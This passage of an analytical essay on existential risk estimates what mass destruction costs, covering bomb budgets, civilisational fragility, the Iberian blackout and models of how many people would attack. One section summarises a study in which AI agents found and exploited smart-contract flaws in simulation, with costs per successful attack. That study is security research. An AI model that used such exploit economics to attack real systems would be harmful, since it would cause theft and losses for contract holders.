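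The chance of success can greatly affect the cost of an attack. If a plan costs $1 million and works one time in ten, an attacker who wants a better than even chance needs seven attempts, which cost $7 million. This assumes the police don't stop the attacker between attempts.

Suppose a group would need $100 million to destroy a city, and would spend 80 per cent of it on a material that governments control and 2 per cent on energy. The table compares the effect of halving the price of energy with the effect of making the controlled material free and easy to get.

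| Invented costs, $ million | At first | Energy at half price | Material free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled material | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Energy | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Equipment | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Skill | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Delivery | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Concealment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected punishment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 99 | 20 |

A group with $25 million could carry out the attack only in the third case. The third column probably understates the change, because buying an illegal material is one of the most likely ways to get caught. If the group no longer had to buy it, it would also spend less on concealment and face a smaller risk of punishment.

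The example also shows how hard it is to reach a total of $50,000. Even if energy and the material were free, the group would still need $18 million, 360 times that amount, so every remaining item would have to become cheap as well.

Energy could matter much more than its 2 per cent share suggests if cheaper energy made a different plan worthwhile. Suppose the group could make the material itself by a wasteful method that cost $300 million, including $280 million for energy. Halving the price of energy would cut this to $160 million, and the group would still prefer its original plan. But if energy fell to a tenth of its price, the wasteful method would cost $48 million and the original plan $98.2 million. Cowen could be right about energy in this way only if some method's cost is nearly all energy.

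### Energy and intelligence as causes of the cost

If we knew what destructive capability costs each actor, the prices of energy and intelligence would add little to our estimate of how many actors could do the harm. Similarly, if we know the price of a house and how much money each family has, we do not need the price of timber to work out who can afford the house, because the price of the house already reflects it.

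Energy prices and progress in AI still help predict the cost of destructive capability, as timber prices help predict what houses will cost next year. They are more useful when they affect a large part of that cost. Nielsen's argument about superintelligence describes intelligence lowering the cost of destructive capability. He locates the fundamental danger in the raw power superintelligence would confer and in "the lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies", rather than in whether the AI escapes human control.

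Cheap energy or capable AI could also make people richer, so more of them could afford a weapon even if its price stayed the same. Anyone counting potential attackers therefore needs to know people's budgets as well as the weapon's cost. Economic growth alone seems unlikely to make much difference, though, since a bomb that costs billions would still be far too expensive for nearly everyone if incomes doubled.

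### What a terrorist's bomb would cost

In 2006 Peter Zimmerman of King's College London and Jeffrey Lewis of Harvard estimated that a terrorist group could build a crude nuclear bomb inside the United States for about $5.4 million, including about $4 million for uranium (Satellite Today, *Nuclear Bomb Could Be Built For $5.4 Million With Common Parts*, 2006). Lewis told reporters that the project was feasible but not easy, and that getting the nuclear material was the hardest part.

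Their total is so much lower than what governments have spent because the group would buy its uranium instead of building an enrichment plant. The estimate therefore holds only if somebody is selling. According to *The Bomb in the Backyard* (Lewis and Zimmerman, 2006), a former Sudanese minister offered aides of Osama bin Laden what he said was weapons-grade uranium for $1.5 million in the early 1990s, and they agreed to buy it. There is no public evidence that al-Qaeda ever obtained any. If only one such offer in ten were genuine, and a buyer could not tell which, the buyer would spend $15 million on average to get the real material, and some of the sellers would probably be undercover police.

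A lack of money does not seem to have been what stopped bin Laden. Satellite Today says his fortune was once estimated at $300 million, more than fifty times the budget. Space War reported that Zimmerman and Lewis acknowledged that they had no evidence that any terrorist group had the necessary expertise. They wrote that bin Laden "perhaps has yet to find his Robert Oppenheimer". If nobody with the right skills will join, a few hundred thousand dollars for salaries is a poor measure of how hard it is for the group to get them.

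The political scientist John Mueller, in *Atomic Obsession* (2010), takes the budget as $10 million and thinks it "seems to understate the costs wildly". The plotters would have to bribe many criminals and officials, each of whom would demand as much as possible. Anyone who learned the plot's purpose could then blackmail the group, which could not safely walk away from them. Mueller thinks $10 million would hardly be enough to buy off three people, and that bribes alone could easily reach ten times that. Even then, someone who had taken a bribe might go to a government that would pay almost anything to stop the attack.

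Mueller also cites an estimate that between 35 and 70 per cent of the cocaine smuggled from South America never arrives. Drug smugglers can accept such losses because the rest of the cocaine pays for them, but a group with a single bomb cannot. If those rates applied to a $10 million bomb, each one that reached its target would cost between $15 million and $33 million on average. The rates may well not apply, since a bomb is a different kind of cargo and in Zimmerman and Lewis's scenario the group builds its bomb inside the target country.

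Mueller does not itemise his own estimate, and he wrote the book to argue that people worry too much about nuclear weapons. His figure for bribes is at best an informed guess. But he is right that betrayal is a cost, one that is easily left out of a budget that starts with a list of equipment. The two estimates differ by a factor of about twenty. Even the lower one depends on finding a seller and is more than a hundred times Cowen's $50,000.

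### Cost per death and cost per square kilometre

Lewis argued that a nuclear bomb would be a bargain for terrorists. By his reckoning it would cost about $100 for each person killed, compared with $180 for the attack on the World Trade Center and $590 for the bombing of the American destroyer USS Cole in 2000. (A $5.4 million bomb that killed 100,000 people would work out at $54 each, so his figure seems to assume a budget nearer $10 million.)

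But the Cole attack killed 17 sailors, so its total cost was about $10,000. It was by far the cheapest of the three attacks to carry out, even though it cost the most per death. A group with $10,000 cannot buy part of a nuclear bomb and kill proportionally fewer people. Total cost therefore determines who can attack at all, though cost per death might matter to an organisation deciding how to spend a large budget.

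Another comparison puts the cost of causing civilian casualties at about $2,000 per square kilometre with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with nerve gas and $1 with biological weapons. Writers on biological weapons often attribute it to experts who advised the United Nations in 1969. Three of these numbers match the Kremlin minutes of 1989, which list 2,000, 800, 60 and 1. The Soviet officials were probably repeating the same comparison. If so, their figures were for a square kilometre and not, as Wellerstein wondered, for a death.

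These figures are a poor guide to what any real attacker would pay. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed roughly 12 square kilometres. At $800 per square kilometre it would have cost about $10,000, but Oppenheimer's estimate implied about $1 million, even for a country that already had the factories. Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological weapons certainly cost it far more than $1. The figures evidently leave out most of the cost of a programme. They also do not specify who the attacker is, how many people in each square kilometre would be hurt, or how likely the attack is to work.

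The largest harm anyone has put a price on is human extinction. In a passage reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn asked readers to assume that "for, say, $10 billion" the United States could build a machine whose only function was to destroy all human life. Kahn called the device entirely hypothetical and chose a round number, though people sometimes treat it as a cost estimate. He wanted to examine such a machine as a deterrent, an idea he rejected, according to Linda Hall Library.

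Kahn's machine would have cost about $3.30 for each of the three billion people alive in 1960, which would have made it the cheapest weapon of all by Lewis's measure. A weapon's price means little unless the amount of harm it can do is also stated. Cowen thought a weapon that could destroy one city might be fairly safe at $10 billion, but a machine that killed everyone would be alarming at that price, because only one government would have to build it and set it off.

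### The falling price of software attacks

Researchers have begun to track the cost of attacks on software from year to year, which nobody can do for a terrorist's nuclear bomb. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for an Anthropic research fellowship, studied smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain with no human operator. A flaw in one can let an outsider take the money, so the researchers could measure what an attack costs and what it earns. They ran every attack in a simulation.

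In October 2025 they had AI agents look for exploitable flaws in 2,849 recently launched contracts that had no known ones. Running an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The agent found two contracts it could exploit, so each find cost $1,738. The average theft would have brought in $1,847, for a profit of $109.

Nearly all the money went on contracts in which the agent found nothing. An attacker could cut the cost by using a cheaper agent or by choosing targets better. If a simple filter removed half of the unpromising contracts, the cost of each successful attack would fall by about half without any improvement in the agent.

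The median number of tokens (the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for) that an agent needed for a successful attack fell by 70 per cent across four generations of Anthropic's models. Xiao and colleagues calculate that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successful attacks for the same computing budget as six months earlier. If the cost of finding a vulnerable contract fell at the same rate, it would drop from $1,738 to about $520 in half a year. Stronger models have since replaced all of those in the study, so the October 2025 prices are probably higher than what an attacker would pay today.

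The $1,738 covers only part of the full cost defined above. It includes the skill and equipment that the AI supplies, but not building the agent, laundering the money or risking prison. The study also reports that the total amount its agents could steal doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year. This is weaker evidence of falling cost, because two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of the value and the amount an agent could take depended mainly on how much money the contract held.

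Theft on this scale falls far short of devastation. The contracts that attackers had exploited since the models' training data ended would have yielded $4.6 million at most. Bostrom counts either mass death or economic ruin as devastation. His economic threshold is a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade, which means a loss of at least $55 trillion a year, about 12 million times as much. Theft also moves wealth from one owner to another without necessarily destroying it. Xiao and colleagues argue that the same skills extend to all kinds of software, and that defenders can use the agents to repair flaws. Their study shows that the cost of one kind of harm can fall quickly, but it can't show how much it would cost to attack, say, a power grid.

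### Problems with the measure

An attacker will choose the cheapest plan, but nobody can list every plan. Even a complete budget for one plan sets only an upper limit on the cost, since someone may find a cheaper way. In the summer of 1933, nobody knew how to build an atomic bomb at any cost, so tracking that cost would have given no warning that Szilard would conceive of the nuclear chain reaction that September. Mueller argues that published budgets can also be too low, because they leave out bribes and betrayal.

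The best reply is that people watching the rival measures would have had no warning in 1933 either. Many costs also fall in stages that people can follow, as the cost of reading a genome did. Someone who tracked the known methods of mass killing could see those changes coming, although an entirely new method would still be a surprise.

The cost depends on laws and policing as well as technology. Nielsen told Cowen that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have agreed not to make nuclear weapons, provides a lot of control over who can produce fissile material. Cowen compared the treaty to the League of Nations and said it would fail when the cost was low. Nielsen agreed that it would fail eventually, but thought this was many decades away. Since the treaty is one reason the cost is high, Cowen must have meant the cost without the treaty.

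It would help to estimate the cost both with and without present controls. In the invented example, the two figures might be $100 million and $20 million, if the material were expensive only because governments restricted it. A widening gap would mean that safety depended increasingly on governments continuing to cooperate. Christiano thinks the world can't put off the need for that cooperation forever.

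There is also nothing special about $50,000. Cowen's two figures differ by a factor of 200,000, and their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about $22 million. Neither he nor Nielsen tried to say whether a bomb at that price would be tolerable. But the view does not depend on an exact threshold. More people can afford a weapon each time its price falls, so it makes more sense to ask how much danger each tenfold fall adds.

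The danger depends partly on motive, which the cost of destruction doesn't measure. One reader of the Econlib post pointed out that terrorists could attack crowded shopping centres cheaply, yet the United States had seen nothing like the September 2001 attacks since. A low cost therefore isn't enough to produce many attacks. This is a good reason to measure motive separately, but cost still matters because people who want to destroy a city can do so only if they can afford the means.

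The measure partly accounts for defence. H is the harm that actually results, so a vaccine that works against a pathogen raises the cost of killing a million people with it. But the measure leaves out what defenders spend. If each attack cost $1,000 and each defence cost $1 million, a country could ruin itself while keeping the harm low. Klein's asymmetry makes this a serious worry, though another reader doubted that the asymmetry was so vast, since people can shield equipment against the electromagnetic pulse weapons then under discussion.

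The view that civilisation is in danger when it becomes cheap to destroy is a definition and predicts nothing by itself, so one might also object that it does little more than restate the fear. Klein's claim that the cost will keep falling is a prediction, and it could turn out to be false for some weapons and true for others. The definition makes it possible to check that claim, and to notice when a striking number, such as Lewis's $100 per death, measures something else.

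The cost also depends on the target. If a society became more fragile, bringing it down could cost far less even if the price of every weapon stayed the same.

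## The claim that complexity makes civilisation fragile

Manheim thinks ordinary technological progress makes a society easier to bring down. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), he argues that civilisation could be in danger even if someone proved that Bostrom's urn contains no black balls, because the white and grey balls accumulate. New inventions tend to depend on earlier ones, so a society that keeps inventing comes to rely on more and more things that can fail.

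In an earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018), Manheim stated the danger more clearly, writing that "ever-smaller shocks" would become able to cause complete collapse. This matters because small shocks are much more common than large ones. If only a once-in-10,000-years shock could bring down civilisation today, someone who lives for 80 years would have less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing it collapse. If society grew so fragile that a once-in-a-century shock was enough, the chance would be 55 per cent, even though the shocks had become no worse.

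### From efficiency to collapse

Manheim's main example is a farm. It once needed a family to run it, a blacksmith and some draft animals. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and a distant server that works out how much to water the corn. If a farm needs every one of its inputs, and they fail independently, its chance of failing is:

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

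Here F₁ is the chance that the first input fails, and so on. If each input has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given year, a farm with three inputs has a 6 per cent chance of failing and a farm with thirty has a 45 per cent chance.

Real farms do better than this because they can often find a substitute. A farmer whose horse died could borrow one, since the neighbours' horses were probably fine. But a server outage affects every farm that uses the server, so the neighbours can't help.

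Farms and firms could pay for spare capacity, but Manheim expects them to buy too little. Suppose a company worth $10 million has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and its failure would cost other people $90 million. Its owners would pay at most $100,000 to remove the risk, although removing it is worth $1 million to everyone together. Manheim therefore calls resilience a public good, something that benefits everybody but that few people have enough reason to pay for.

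Firms may also not know what they depend on. Carmakers had tried to protect themselves against supply disruptions, but after the Japanese tsunami of 2011 they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down. Manheim cites research on several industries in which 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the supply chain.

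Failures like this are a long way from the end of civilisation. Manheim says that a collapse would require three more conditions:

- People can't go back to something simpler, because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who knew how to use it have retired.
- Failures are rare enough that people build systems far too complex to maintain or replace before anything goes badly wrong.
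- A failure in one system spreads to others, or many systems fail together because they share a weak point.

The second condition, that failures are rare, matters because small failures make people look for weaknesses and pay to fix them. If engineers prevent nearly all small failures, society can go on adding complexity for decades without finding out how badly a large one would spread. Manheim's draft calls this problem a "complexity overhang".

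### A fifth kind of vulnerable world

Manheim presents fragility as an addition to Bostrom's four types of vulnerability. It requires no single dangerous invention and no intent to harm. It most resembles Type-2b, where small harms add up, and Manheim compares it to pollution. But pollution does damage as it builds up, while a fragile society may work very well until a shock hits.

Manheim thinks that the global governance Bostrom wants could plausibly help with fragility, but that preventive policing and reducing the number of people with terrible motives would not. Earthquakes and software bugs would still happen even if nobody wanted to cause harm.

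Collapse would not necessarily mean extinction. Manheim writes in his draft that some self-sufficient group would probably survive even if food supplies failed almost completely. However, he worries that shortages would develop gradually, and that in a closely connected world hungry people would find such groups and take what they had.

### Why a weaker weapon might be enough

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the hazard, the event that starts a disaster, from the society's vulnerability to it. It uses "amplification" for the process that makes the final damage much larger than the initial damage. For example, in March 2021 a single container ship stuck in the Suez Canal cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

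An attack with a cheap weapon is a hazard in this sense, so its harm depends partly on amplification. If each attack killed 100,000 people, it would take 12,000 attacks to reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. It would take 1,200 if the disruption after each attack killed nine more people for every direct victim, and 120 if it killed 99 more.

Fragility therefore makes destructive capability cheaper, because more of the cheap plans do enough harm. This probably matters most for weapons such as malicious software, which stop things working without directly killing many people. A bomb or a pathogen would be deadly even in a very robust society.

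But an attacker has to find the weak point. Manheim assumes that fragility is hard to identify, and a weakness that engineers have missed for years may be just as hard for a terrorist to find. Hidden fragility might therefore help a lucky attacker more than a clever one. It would matter more if there were many attackers, since one of them could hit a weak point by accident.

### How Spain and Portugal lost power

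On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity in the worst European blackout for more than 20 years. Nobody attacked the grid, but the event shows in detail how a local fault can spread. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event | Generation lost (megawatts) |
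|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Wind and solar generation disconnects in Granada | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar generation disconnects in Badajoz | 727 |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar generation disconnects in five provinces | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | |

The three disconnections add up to 2,010 megawatts. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) estimates other losses at 525 megawatts, which brings the total to about 2.5 gigawatts. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the blackout then cut off 25,638 megawatts of demand in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, together nearly 90 times the first loss.

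The fault spread because the voltage was too high. Generators disconnect at high voltage to prevent damage, but while connected they can also hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth along the lines without doing useful work. Each group that disconnected stopped absorbing it, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

The grid had protection against the failures its operators expected. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, says the grid held enough reserve to cover the sudden loss of two nuclear units, or 2 gigawatts. Automatic systems also cut off some customers, as they should when there is too little power. Neither measure could correct excessive voltage, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe. Manheim likewise says that engineered systems in general tolerate the faults their designers anticipated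 and may tolerate little else.

Several other details fit his account. Operators had to switch on some of the voltage-lowering equipment by hand, and they ran out of time with about 42 per cent of its capacity still disconnected. Earlier that day they had damped oscillations in the grid, but doing so raised the voltage. Some conventional generators did not provide the voltage control that the rules required, and they faced no financial penalty. Manheim would expect companies to underinvest in a grid's stability under those conditions.

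The blackout is weaker evidence for his view that new technology tends to be more fragile than what it replaces. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy. Spanish wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, but they were following the rules. The investigators found no single cause and recommended solutions that engineers can already install.

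The damage spread beyond the electricity system. According to *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*, by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, all trains and metros stopped, traffic lights went out and airlines cancelled most flights. Polycrisis researchers study this kind of spread on a global scale. In one model that Arnscheidt and colleagues describe, slow stresses weaken a system until a trigger pushes it into crisis, and stresses and triggers in one system can affect others. *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) focuses on the stresses that drive such crises.

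People's reactions can make a crisis worse too. When food prices jump, governments often restrict trade to protect their own citizens, which usually pushes prices up further. Arnscheidt and colleagues say that research on linked crises has so far dealt little with nuclear weapons, pandemics or AI, so it is of limited help in judging what a cheap weapon would do.

### How well complex societies recover

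Power returned to all of Portugal within 12 hours and all of Spain within 16. pv Europe, a solar industry magazine, reports that the investigators credited thorough restoration procedures and fallback plans. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* explains that the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance because its grid automatically disconnected from Spain's. Connections to other grids then helped the recovery. Spain began its restart with power from France and Morocco, and Portugal restarted two power stations on its own before getting support from Spain.

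The economy also recovered quickly. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* used payment data to estimate that Spanish household spending fell by 34 per cent that day. Extra spending over the next two days offset more than half of that fall, and the bank put the final loss at less than €400 million, or under 0.1 per cent of that quarter's output. *Are we prepared for the next blackout in Spain?*, from the business school Esade, cites higher estimates, with a maximum of €800 million from the economy minister and €1.6 billion from a business association. Even €1.6 billion is small for a country that lost all its mainland electricity for most of a day.

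The harm to people was more serious. A preprint, *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimates that 167 more people than expected died in Spain over the following two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. The increase was greatest among women aged 85 and over. There was no clear increase in Portugal.

The blackout fits Manheim's second and third conditions quite well, because failures on this scale had been rare in Europe and this one spread very fast. It does not fit his first condition, because engineers could restore the existing system and did not need to replace it with something simpler. Collapse depends on that condition, and a day-long blackout is weak evidence about what would happen in one that lasted a year. An accident also leaves most equipment intact, whereas an attacker might destroy it.

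The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test. Early on, the IMF (2020), which lends to governments in financial trouble, warned that growing fragility would expose the world to further shocks and possibly existential threats. Air travel helped the virus spread quickly. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that the number of air passengers doubled to 4 billion a year between 2000 and 2019, and say that economic and social disruption added to the harm.

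But the world economy shrank by only about 3 per cent in 2020 and more than made up the loss the next year. Many office workers moved their jobs online within weeks, and several countries had approved vaccines before the end of 2020. A simpler society would have had fewer flights to carry the virus, but no internet to work on and no industry able to make billions of vaccine doses. Covid-19 killed roughly 15 million people in the pandemic's first two years, about an eightieth of Bostrom's threshold. A disease that killed a much larger share of the people it infected, including the workers who run farms and power stations, would have been a harder test.

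These recoveries do not refute Manheim, because connections can make a society better at surviving small shocks and worse at surviving large ones. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate this with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties them together, each ladder is much less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all do. Similarly, trade lets a country with a bad harvest buy food from one with a good harvest, but it would help little if harvests failed everywhere. Spain could restart with power from its neighbours, but no country could do that after a global collapse.

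Manheim also says that his hypothesis fails if new technology starts to favour robustness over efficiency in every critical system, if society becomes so rich that it can easily afford spare capacity, or if engineers get good enough at finding hidden weaknesses. Either of the first two changes might, for example, give each of the modern farm's thirty inputs a backup. If each backup failed just as often as the original but independently of it, the farm's yearly chance of failing would drop from 45 per cent to about 1 per cent. A backup that depended on the same factory as the original, though, would not help when that factory closed.

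Manheim's examples show convincingly that hidden dependence exists, but not that society as a whole is getting more fragile. His claim that collapse approaches certainty requires fragility to keep growing faster than people can correct it. The weaker version described in the EA Forum entry is easier to defend. In this version, collapse is not inevitable but still deserves great concern because rebuilding an advanced society would be very difficult. For instance, survivors could salvage metal from ruined cities, but they might have trouble restarting industry because earlier generations have burned most of the easily accessible fossil fuels.

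### Making society less fragile

Manheim wants research funders to invest explicitly in technologies that promote resilience, and to consider how each new technology could fail and what else would fail with it. He also recommends looking for fragility in existing systems and reducing it where this is cheap. Organisations can help by sharing information and letting more people make decisions, so that one mistake does less damage.

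The kind of backup matters as well. In an ecosystem, several different species may do the same job, and a disease that kills one will often spare the others. Engineers usually install a second copy of the same machine or program, which may fail for the same reason as the first. Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend keeping a variety of responses to a disruption, maintaining backups for critical infrastructure and dividing it into modules. These measures cost money and sacrifice some efficiency, which is why companies tend not to take them unprompted.

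Manheim warns that moderate spending could even make matters worse by preventing the small failures that would have revealed a larger problem. Regular testing can help avoid this by letting operators find weaknesses without waiting for an accident. After the Iberian blackout, some of the power stations that were supposed to start without outside electricity failed to do so, and ENTSO-E recommends testing that ability.

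## How many people would use a cheap weapon

Unlike the collapse Manheim describes, an attack with a cheap weapon needs a willing attacker, whatever made the weapon cheap. Bostrom assumes that any large population contains some willing attackers, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual". But if very few people would ever buy a $50,000 bomb, Cowen could be right in his hunch that a world with such bombs might be more stable than people expect.

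### Sotos's formula

The physician John Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, a paper he first circulated in 2017, reduced the problem to two numbers. E is how many people are able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. Each person refrains for a year with probability 1 − P. If they all decide independently, the chance that civilisation survives for y years is:

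S(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The median survival time is the number of years it takes for this chance to fall to one half. When P is small, that is about 0.7/(E × P), because the natural logarithm of 2 is roughly 0.7.

Sotos was thinking of engineered pathogens. He estimated E roughly from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, which listed about 180,000 people who had written papers on genetics.

| Yearly chance per person (P) | Expected attacks per year | Median survival |
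|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.18 | 4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.018 | 39 years |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00018 | 3,900 years |

These figures only illustrate the formula. Nobody has measured P or shown that even one of those authors could end civilisation. Sotos concludes that the median survival time is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology and society. He offers this as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations among so many stars. After 80 times the median, the chance of survival has halved 80 times, so about one civilisation in 10^24 would remain.

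P is a chance per year and is easy to confuse with a share of the population, such as Bostrom's suggestion that more than one person in a million may be beyond deterrence. If one able person in a million would attack at some point in a 50-year adult life, P is only one in 50 million. With 180,000 able people, the median is then about 190 years, instead of the 4 years given by a P of one in a million.

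The formula also assumes that E, the number of able people, stays fixed, which probably makes it too optimistic when P is low. If P is one in a billion but E doubles every decade, the median falls from 3,900 years to about 80, by which time 48 million people would have the ability.

*Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, an earlier paper by the mathematician Joshua Cooper (2013), argued that any species able to build rockets will soon use its computers to work out its own genetics, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. The model's figure of about 8,000 years is, as Sotos describes it, the time until fewer than 4,000 people are left alive. Civilisation would have fallen long before that, so the figure is less reassuring than it seems. Cooper's inputs imply about 1,000 attacks in the first year, with attacks becoming rarer as the number of possible attackers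 shrinks. At the same rate per person, a remnant of 10,000 people would produce roughly one attack every thousand years, so most of the 8,000 years is presumably the slow decline of a few survivors.

### How many people could pay

Sotos estimates E from people's training. Someone who shares Cowen's worry would estimate it from the weapon's price and people's wealth. The *Global Wealth Report 2025*, from the bank UBS, counts about 60 million adults with more than $1 million, nearly 690 million with more than $100,000 and about 2.3 billion with more than $10,000. Published rich lists include about 3,000 billionaires. The table's figure for $50,000 is an interpolation.

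| Price of the weapon | Adults who own at least that much | Attacks per year if P is 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3,000 | 0.0003 |
| $1 million | 60 million | 6 |
| $100,000 | 690 million | 69 |
| $50,000 | 1 billion | 100 |
| $10,000 | 2.3 billion | 230 |

A fall in price from $1 billion to $1 million multiplies the number of possible buyers by 20,000, while a further fall to $50,000 multiplies it by only about 17. If price were all that mattered, it would be much too late to start worrying when a bomb cost $50,000.

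Wealth is a crude measure of what someone can spend. Much of it is in houses and pensions, which people can't turn into cash quickly. But an attacker who expects to die can borrow without planning to repay, and members of a group can pool their savings, as Aum Shinrikyo's followers did.

A far more serious problem is that most people who could afford to build a weapon wouldn't know how. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy says of tacit knowledge in biology that having a recipe doesn't mean you can bake a soufflé. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that about 89,000 people could currently engineer a virus, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000. Sotos's figure of 180,000 is well within that range. Even if the work cost only $50,000, a billion people could afford it, but perhaps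 one in 11,000 of them could do it.

The third column of the table therefore applies only if somebody sells finished weapons or if using one takes no skill. Otherwise the number of attackers depends on whichever is scarcer, money or skill, and for most known weapons of mass destruction, skill and controlled materials are much scarcer than money.

### Weapons that take thousands of attacks

In Sotos's formula, the first use of the weapon ends civilisation. That is a reasonable simplification for a pathogen that could kill billions, but a few cheap nuclear bombs would kill far fewer people. If each bomb killed 100,000, it would take 12,000 of them to reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths.

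Suppose a billion people could buy such a bomb, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance (P) of using it in a given year. Sotos's formula would give civilisation a median survival time of about eight months. But there would be only one attack a year on average, and the deaths would take 12,000 years to reach the threshold. If P were one in a million, there would be 1,000 attacks a year, and the deaths would reach it in 12 years. The danger to civilisation from such a bomb therefore depends on whether P is nearer to one in a million or one in a billion. If a billion people owned a single-use doomsday weapon, either value would soon be fatal.

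Devastation could come much sooner if an early attack made people flee the cities or set off an accidental war, though a single explosion would not necessarily do either.

The need for many attacks also matters because people would react. Sotos's P is constant over time, which makes sense if the first attack leaves nobody to learn from it. But someone trying to destroy thousands of cities would face a public that had changed its laws and habits after the first was destroyed. Even with a pathogen, failed attempts would probably come before a successful one, although governments don't always notice them. The Japanese authorities missed Aum's biological attacks for years.

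P may change for the attackers as well. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks*, a 2014 study, found that a group's attacks tend to kill more people as it approaches a very deadly one, and fewer immediately afterwards. The study covers existing groups with conventional weapons, so we can't use it to estimate P, but it is evidence against treating the risk from any one group as constant. It also suggests that rising deaths can warn of some very deadly attacks.

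The assumption that people act independently is doubtful too. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999 wanted to match the bombing in Oklahoma City four years earlier, and later killers have imitated them. People may also work together, and a team of ten is one potential attacker rather than ten.

Whether imitation raises or lowers the risk to civilisation depends on how destructive the weapon is. Suppose there are 100 attacks in a thousand years, either scattered at random or, because attackers copy each other, in ten bursts of ten. Bursts are better if one attack is enough to end civilisation, because the average wait for the first attack is about 100 years instead of 10. They are worse if it takes many attacks, because the damage arrives faster than people can rebuild.

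### People who wanted to kill everyone

The philosopher Émile Torres complains that researchers study weapons of mass destruction in detail but lump their possible users together as "terrorists" or "psychopaths". In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) points out that someone who deliberately caused human extinction would have to want everyone else dead and not mind dying too. This excludes most of the actors people usually worry about. States want to survive. Nationalist and Marxist terrorists want to change society, so they need people to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for instance, wanted the Irish people to live in a united Ireland.

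Torres knows of no notable group that has wanted both to die and to kill everyone else. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in 1997 thought they were leaving for a spacecraft, and did not try to kill anyone else. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring on Armageddon but taught that people under its protection would survive. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, describe Aum's aim as extinction, which is hard to reconcile with that teaching. They also mention R.I.S.E., a group that hoped to save nature by killing most of humanity with biological weapons, and the Gaia Liberation Front, which argued that engineered viruses could wipe out humanity.

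These examples prove that the motive exists, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is. Researchers remember the groups that wrote manifestos and have no count of the people who had similar thoughts and did nothing.

Causing collapse takes a less extreme motive than causing extinction. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial civilisation but not to kill everyone. Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button that ended it. By the same reasoning, E × P is larger for devastation in Bostrom's sense than for extinction, and larger still for the loss of one city, because an extortionist or a separatist might find that useful.

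Torres thinks the largest group of potential attackers is probably people with private grievances. The Columbine killers murdered 13 people with guns, but they had also planted propane bombs that could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria if they had worked. An attack's death toll can therefore be far lower than the attacker intended. Torres finds it plausible that the killers would have pressed a doomsday button, but this is a guess, and someone who wants to kill everyone at their school doesn't necessarily want to kill everyone in the world.

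P might also include people who never meant any harm. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) imagines 500 people who each have access to a doomsday button and a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that at least one of them presses it within ten years is over 99 per cent. The yearly chance per person is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher than in the most pessimistic row of Sotos's table. Torres chose the number for illustration, but professional laboratories do make serious mistakes. One contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a dangerous bird flu. If amateurs worked with comparable organisms, accidents could easily outnumber attacks. Nobody makes a bomb by mistake, as Viscount Maugham said in 1945, so accidents matter much less for bombs.

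### How often people use the means they have

One way to estimate how many people would use such a weapon is to look at people who can already kill many others easily. An airline pilot can kill a planeload of people on any working day. Investigators have blamed a pilot's deliberate act for roughly half a dozen airline crashes since the early 1980s, although some of these findings are disputed. If there were 200,000 airline pilots on average over that period, this comes to about one deliberate crash a year for every 1.4 million pilots.

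The figure for guns is lower. Most American adults can get a gun, and the United States has about six public shootings a year that kill at least four people, not counting family murders and gang violence. This means about one adult in 40 million commits such a shooting each year.
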